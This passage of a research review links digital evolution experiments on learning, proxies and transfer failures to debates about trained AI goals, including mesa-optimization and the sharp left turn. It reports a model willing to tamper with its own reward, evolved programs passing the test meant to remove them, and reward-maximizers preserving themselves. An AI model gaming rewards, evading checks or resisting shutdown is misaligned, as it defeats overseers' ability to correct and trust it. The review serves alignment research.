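Ferguson (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*, made the trails completely random, so the first turn could go either way. Learning evolved in 50 of 4,000 populations, or 1.25 per cent (interval 0.9 to 1.6). Pontes and colleagues had found no learning in 50 runs with unpredictable starts. At a rate of 1.25 per cent, 50 runs would produce no learners about 53 per cent of the time, so their result was not strong evidence that learning couldn't evolve there. The tasks also differed. Ferguson's programs could undo a wrong turn with one instruction, while the earlier ones had to walk back and reorient themselves.

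Learning was rare in Ferguson's experiment, even though the learners had the highest fitness of any group. Most populations apparently never reached it, since 53 per cent ended up correcting errors and 43 per cent handled too few moves to classify.

Ferguson replayed all 50 successful lineages, starting each replay with a full population of identical programs so that none died out. In every lineage, one step raised the chance of learning by at least 20 percentage points, and the largest such rises averaged 42 points. Some of this increase reflects the same bias towards lucky jumps. In 28 of the 50 lineages, the step had no detectable effect on fitness, so someone watching the population at the time could not have told that learning had become more likely.

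Ten lineages never evolved learning. In seven of them, the chance of evolving it never exceeded 6 per cent, but in one it reached 46 per cent before the opportunity passed. A simple count of failed runs therefore doesn't show how close each one came to success.

Researchers could study fear with the same method, by restarting one of Kanagawa and Doya's runs from before its prey split into two lineages and seeing how often the fearful one prevailed. They would need saved populations but not the same random numbers. Bejjani and colleagues found that reusing a random seed doesn't reliably reproduce a run on modern graphics processors anyway, because tiny rounding differences grow over many steps.

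### Four causes of failure

Most of the failures in new conditions have one of four causes. Some of these failures happened in experiments, and others are predictions based on how the agents work.

| Cause | Failures that researchers observed | Failures inferred from the mechanism | Did varied worlds help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cue that never varied | The step-counter on three of four new trails, most cue-learning programs on trails that began differently | Beach foragers on a mirror-image coast | Probably, but the evidence is a comparison of two programs |
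| A proxy that came apart from its benefit | Robots still drawn to blue light after others had begun lighting up away from food | Pitfall-seekers where no food collects, agents that value even-numbered states that have become harmful | Untested for these drives |
| A learning rule tuned to one range of payoffs | Agents that had never met a task that rewarded risk | Novelty-seeking foragers whose food stays in one place | Yes for risk, in 100 simulations per mixture of tasks |
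| Partners who changed | Signalling robots among strangers | Robots that free stuck clones, paired with selfish strangers | Random partners prevented helping from evolving |

The step-counter's environment had only two right-turn trails, 132 and 133 cells long, and each program had a one in four chance of starting on the same trail as its parent. Selection could therefore repeatedly favor programs that happened to fit those lengths. A fair test of whether varied trails help would be to take the most common program from every run on these trails and on Grabowski's mixed ones, and count how many could finish a new trail.

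The largest gap in the evidence is on proxies. Nobody has evolved agents in a world where food collects around only some pitfalls, or moved Batali and Grundy's agents to a world with different harmful states. The game agents' results with the coin and the cheese give some reason to expect that variety during evolution would help. An old drive also doesn't always do harm in a new world, since the Avida prey that evolved with predators did well without them.

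Homma and Takezawa provide the best evidence that variety helps, because they changed only the mixture of tasks. The tasks that rewarded risk made most of the difference, so the kind of variety matters too. Too much variety can prevent learning, as it did in Niv and colleagues' fields where both colours of flower varied.

Robots that met random partners hardly helped them, and none of ten populations that could remember past help evolved reciprocity (interval for the rate: 0 to 31 per cent). A more varied world makes a flexible drive useful, but that drive can evolve by selection only if the intermediate stages are useful too.

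As Pontes and colleagues argued, learning also needs something predictable to build on. Ferguson's 50 learners show that the order of the turns doesn't have to be predictable. Forward and error cues kept fixed values in that experiment, so programs could still inherit responses to them. But learning evolved far less often than in the 2023 study. Variety may not be the only reason, because Ferguson also doubled a program's speed for each correct move, which penalized mistakes more heavily.

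Experiments with only one or two varied worlds can't separate such effects well. The University of Vermont's *One and Done Not Enough* describes a study there that compared how artificial organisms evolved in 105 changing environments, with cycles like those between hot and cold or drought and rain. A similar study of fear of pitfalls, or attraction to them, could vary how often food collects near the pitfalls. At each level, it could count how many runs evolve avoidance and how many of those populations still avoid pitfalls in a new world.

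## What evolved drives can tell us about trained AI systems

The missing transfer tests could show what evolved drives do in new worlds. Whether the results would apply to AI depends on how closely selection resembles neural network training. Researchers disagree about this, mostly when arguing about human evolution, which some treat as a warning about AI.

### The warning from human evolution

Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people mostly care about things like food, friendship and comfort, and some decide not to have children. Training a network on a reward might likewise produce a system that pursues things other than that reward.

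In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) compare training to evolution in detail. They call the training process a base optimizer, because it searches for network weights that score well on a base objective, such as reward. If the resulting network itself searches for plans that score well by some internal standard, they call it a mesa-optimizer and the standard its mesa-objective. The two objectives can differ, because training selects networks by their behaviour and not by the standard behind it. In the analogy, evolution is the base optimizer and the human brain is a mesa-optimizer. Plants only carry out responses that evolution fixed, and most of the Avida programs and small robots are more like plants.

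A trained agent may pursue a proxy instead of the intended objective, partly because training may be unable to separate the two. Suppose an agent earns reward when a lamp is lit, and only a button can light it. An agent that seeks button presses and one that seeks light will behave identically, so they get the same score. Proxies also save computation. A child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing a toe without working out that the injury would slightly lower its chance of reproducing 20 years later. Proxies can also be simpler to build in. Early humans could sense food and pain but not DNA, so a brain that valued genetic fitness directly would have needed an innate model of it.

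Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an "evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but they don't expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny. Their reasons for expecting proxies don't depend on the comparison.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* applies similar reasoning to language models trained with human feedback. As a rule of thumb, a model is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. An unwanted goal can correlate with reward if the reward contains the same mistake across many tasks, for example because people approve of convincing but false answers, or if the goal helps with most tasks, as acquiring resources does. The paper compares such goals to the human desire for approval, which evolved in small groups but now leads people to seek the approval of strangers all over the world.

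### Does training on reward create a desire for reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) objects to the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. Reward changes a network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later discovers that the button controls its training, it has no particular reason to press it, since training never strengthened any interest in the button. The robot might even avoid the button, because pressing it could make the robot stop caring about rubbish.

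Turner argues that selection for reward need not produce agents that try to maximize reward, since selection for genetic fitness did not produce creatures that try to maximize fitness. He agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a desire for it, but he draws a different practical lesson. He advises developers to stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximize and instead ask which habits of thought their rewards strengthen.

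The CoinRun agent fits Turner's account, since it learned to run to the right and not to seek reward itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that maximizes reward would do best to preserve itself and tamper with its reward, if it could do both. That can be true even if training rarely produces such an agent, so it doesn't refute Turner.

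Hacker-Opus, a model that Anthropic trained in environments where it could cheat, is a harder case for Turner's argument. It expressed a strong desire to satisfy its grader and was willing to tamper with its own reward. But the robot in Turner's example starts out knowing nothing about rewards, whereas a language model has already read about them, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner wrote that he had not yet tried to analyse how earlier training on text would affect his argument. He also thought that the most direct way to produce an agent that wants reward is to start with one that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

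### Is evolution the right comparison?

Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) breaks the analogy into three assumptions: an outer search finds an inner program, the search does most of the design work, and the inner program can then work without the search. Byrnes doubts that all three will hold for AI with general human-level abilities, because people designed the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Automated search is better suited to programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles.

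Byrnes prefers to compare evolution to the engineers who write an AI's code, the human genome to that code, a person's lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult to a trained model. He expects serious problems with unintended goals either way, so he does not conclude that AI will be safe.

Language models complicate Byrnes's first objection. He accepted that GPT-3, an early large language model, was in some sense a learning algorithm found by automated search, but he doubted that this kind of learning would be enough. Later models can pick up habits within a conversation while their weights stay fixed, as Vaid's agents did when they copied cheating. Engineers wrote the training algorithm for such models, but not the procedure the models use to learn from a conversation.

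Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human evolution worked in a way no sensible developer would copy. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that its safety training does not keep up with. Pope notes that a brain making two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, death erased nearly everything a brain had learned. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of it, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

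To repeat this, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose training objective ignores human values, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Pope thinks developers have no reason to do so, because they get better results by using most of their computing power on a single large training run.

In a separate objection about goals, he rejects modern humans as an example of a system that behaved well in training and went wrong in a new environment. A child who grows up with ice cream learns from eating it, so ancient and modern humans are two training runs in different environments. Comparing them doesn't show how one trained system would behave if its environment changed after training.

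*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023) replies that parts of Pope's evolutionary history are misleading. In later comments on the essay, a reader asked whether models that reason at length before answering now nearly meet his three conditions. Another reader answered that developers can train a model on the content of its reasoning, whereas an animal's experiences don't enter its genes, and that the model keeps what it already knew about human values.

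### Matching experiments to kinds of training

Pope's objection about goals applies to some digital evolution experiments and not to others, because they differ in what selection changes.

| What selection changed | Examples | Closest step in AI development | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | Step-counting program, signalling robots, beach foragers | Adjusting a model's weights by reinforcement learning | Training calculates a change for each weight instead of trying random changes |
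| An inherited reward | Kanagawa and Doya's prey, Batali and Grundy's agents | Choosing a reward and training a new model on it | Developers can read, test and replace the reward |
| A learning rule | Niv and colleagues' bees, Homma and Takezawa's agents | Adjusting settings such as the learning rate | Developers write the rule and usually tune only a few numbers |

The step-counting program, like the CoinRun agent, was a finished policy in a new situation, and it didn't learn afresh on the new trails. Pope says human history has no example of this case. Kanagawa and Doya's prey are more like humans, since every newborn has to learn from scratch. If their pitfall-seeking agents were born into a world where food no longer gathered near pitfalls, that would be a new training run using the reward that evolved in the old world.

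AI developers can make the same mistake by reusing a reward whose assumptions no longer hold. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. The best reward in Singh and colleagues' hunger-and-thirst world mixed the two by penalizing thirst, which mattered only as an obstacle to eating.

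Evolved rewards can therefore show how a useful reward becomes a bad one, and evolved policies can show how a finished agent fails when moved to a new environment. Neither failure requires the huge imbalance between learning and evolution that Pope describes. A prey generation in Kanagawa and Doya's default world lasted about 21,000 steps on average, not a billion, and Batali and Grundy's agents made at most 8,000 learning updates in a lifetime. The CoinRun agent learned its proxy without any evolution. Pope may still be right that the imbalance explains the sudden growth of human abilities.

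### How similar are selection and gradient training?

Selection on a policy can move it in nearly the same direction as gradient training, the standard way of adjusting a neural network. Suppose a parent has network weights θ and fitness F. It has many children, whose weights differ from its own by small, independent random amounts with variance σ², and the children reproduce in proportion to their fitness. The average weights of the next generation then shift by about

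Δθ ≈ σ² × ∇F / F,

where ∇F lists how steeply fitness rises with each weight. If F is 10, the slope for one weight is 5 and σ² is 0.01, that weight increases by about 0.005. Gradient training on the same score would also change each weight in proportion to its slope.

This holds only on average and for small changes, so it does not apply to Avida, where a mutation replaces a whole instruction. The number of weights also matters, because a random change to n weights typically has only about 1/√n of its length in the most useful direction. That fraction is one half for the four reward weights of Kanagawa and Doya's prey, but one hundredth for a network with 10,000 weights. Gradient training estimates the useful direction for all the weights together, which makes it practical for networks with billions of them.

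Digital evolution is closer to AI training than biological evolution is in one respect. Hubinger and colleagues describe DNA as an "information funnel" because a genome specifies a brain only indirectly, which favours compact designs. Gradient training sets a network's weights directly. Selection did the same in many of the robot and foraging experiments, where each gene determined a connection in the network.

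Evolution and training differ more in their feedback. Selection was often based on a single number at the end of a life, while a game agent can receive rewards throughout a game, and a language model learning from text gets an error signal for every word or word fragment it predicts. More feedback makes learning faster and can expose some wrong goals, but it can't separate two goals that would earn the same feedback at every step. The CoinRun agent and the step-counting program went wrong in similar ways despite being shaped by very different processes, which suggests that the uniform training levels mattered more than the method of changing the policy.

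Results that depend on competition between relatives are much less likely to carry over. Robots evolved to free stuck partners when the partners were clones, but ordinary gradient training has no relatives through which a tendency to help could spread. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they say that human love and friendship depended on features of natural selection that gradient training lacks. On this view, AI is more worrying the less its training resembles evolution. The robot experiments partly support this argument, because whether the robots helped depended on how the researchers grouped them. But language models also learn from human descriptions of kindness, and *Alignment Pretraining* showed that training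 text about AI can change how well a model behaves.

Unlike natural selection, developers can also inspect a model during training, change its data or stop the run. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to the same book, argues that training a model for a particular task is less like natural selection than the book suggests. Many digital evolution experiments were already a kind of breeding. The signalling robots, which were selected using a score their designers chose, are therefore a closer comparison for task training than Bejjani and colleagues' ecology, where agents only had to survive and reproduce. However, developers' ability to intervene helps only if they notice the problem, and Ofria's programs evolved to pass the test meant to remove them.

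### How much weight evolution should carry

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers too little evidence for its conclusion. The book argues, in part, that nobody could easily have predicted ice cream from human evolution, so nobody will easily predict what a powerful AI system will do. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals for humans to betray, though it accepts that the argument can be restated in terms of a score. It also says that direct evidence about AI systems is much better than evidence from evolution.

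Human evolution is a single run, and by the calculation used for the experiments, one out of one is compatible with any rate from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Other animals add less evidence than we might expect from their number, because they share ancestors with humans and probably can't form the idea of genetic fitness, let alone pursue it. Digital evolution avoids some of these problems, because researchers can repeat it, remove a suspected cause and inspect an inherited reward. But the game agents of Langosco and colleagues are better evidence about neural networks, and tests of current language models are better evidence about those models.

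In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes tries to save what is useful in the analogy between evolution and AI training. He agrees with Pope that the two are too different to support detailed predictions. He replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary designer who built humans 100,000 years ago to spread their genes. Ev gave humans a learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as a liking for sugar, tested them in Africa and left. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games, contraceptives and drugs that suppress hunger. Humans still have the drives she gave them, but they have changed their world so much that those drives lead to behaviour she didn't expect.

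Byrnes also cites a reply from Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who think Ev could be fairly satisfied because humans have not died out and most still want children. He answers that this depends on what she originally wanted, and that the changes are far from over. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) also uses Ev to reconcile Byrnes's view with Pope's. In this version, the danger depends on how long an AI system can learn and change its surroundings before someone checks on it.

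### The case that open-ended training is unpredictable

Some open-ended training can reasonably be described as having no designer, because no person chooses each new task or world. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman argued in 2020 that open-ended systems pose a distinct safety problem, because the creativity that makes them useful also makes them hard to control. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* likewise warns that such systems are hard to predict and to keep aligned as they keep producing new things.

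Byrnes gives a mechanism by which a system could stay capable as new options open up to it, without keeping the goals its designers wanted. The system can keep moving beyond its training if it generates ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them. Science works this way, and each round gives people new options. Trying an idea in the world shows whether it works, since a faulty aeroplane crashes, but there is no equally reliable test of whether a system's goals are still the intended ones.

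Hide-and-seek produced a small surprise of this kind when seekers learned to ride on boxes after the researchers thought the game had reached its last stage. As far as anyone could tell, the seekers were still pursuing the goal of seeing the hiders. New strategies are not evidence of new goals, and a definition of open-endedness that requires unpredictable products doesn't imply that the goals will be unpredictable.

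### The case that variety makes goals more robust

Adding a new kind of world to training creates another chance to distinguish a wrong goal from the intended one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes did this with varied levels, and XLand did it with varied goals.

Byrnes attributes a further reason for optimism to Pope and Beren Millidge. People often know what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a dangerous virus can still oppose making one. If a model learns such preferences well, they could guide it in situations where its abilities exceed its teachers'. Byrnes doubts that the preferences would survive repeated changes in what the model knows and can do.

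*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* predicts that a wider range of tasks will remove many accidental links between a proxy and reward, but not all. Acquiring resources is useful in so many tasks that adding more tasks could strengthen its link to reward. Variety would then remove narrow proxies, such as corners and colours, but leave those linked to reward in almost every task. To weaken the link with resources, designers would have to include tasks where gathering more than necessary lowers the reward.

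Variety may also change what kind of agent pursues the goal. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model in which training has a total of P units of optimization to spend on N situations, each of which needs a different policy. The agent can do x units of searching for itself in each situation, but producing an agent that can do so costs f(x) of the total. The best amount of search is

x* = arg maxₓ [(P − f(x)) / N + x].

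Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x². With 10 situations, the best x is 0.5, and with 100 it is 5. As the number of situations grows, training can do less direct tuning for each one, so it gains more from an agent that can work out what to do. The researchers call this a toy model. If it is roughly right, varied training would make wrong goals rarer but make agents better at pursuing the ones that remain.

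### What each case predicts

An experiment could test both cases by saving copies of an agent throughout open-ended training. Researchers would freeze each copy and place it in worlds that separate the intended goal from many possible proxies, including some that nobody had thought of when training began.

If variety makes goals robust, later copies should pursue proxies less often, even in kinds of worlds absent from training. If open-ended training is unpredictable in the way that matters for safety, later copies should pass the old tests but keep developing new unintended goals, and good results from one copy should be of little use in predicting how the next will behave. Hubinger and colleagues' model also allows a mixed result, in which fewer copies pursue a wrong goal but those that do overcome more obstacles to reach it.

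The researchers could also vary how long the system trains before they examine it and correct the reward or the worlds. If Byrnes's story of Ev is right, longer gaps between checks would produce larger surprises, especially if the agents can change their own surroundings. If most proxies come from uniform worlds instead, adding the right variety at the start should help more than checking often.
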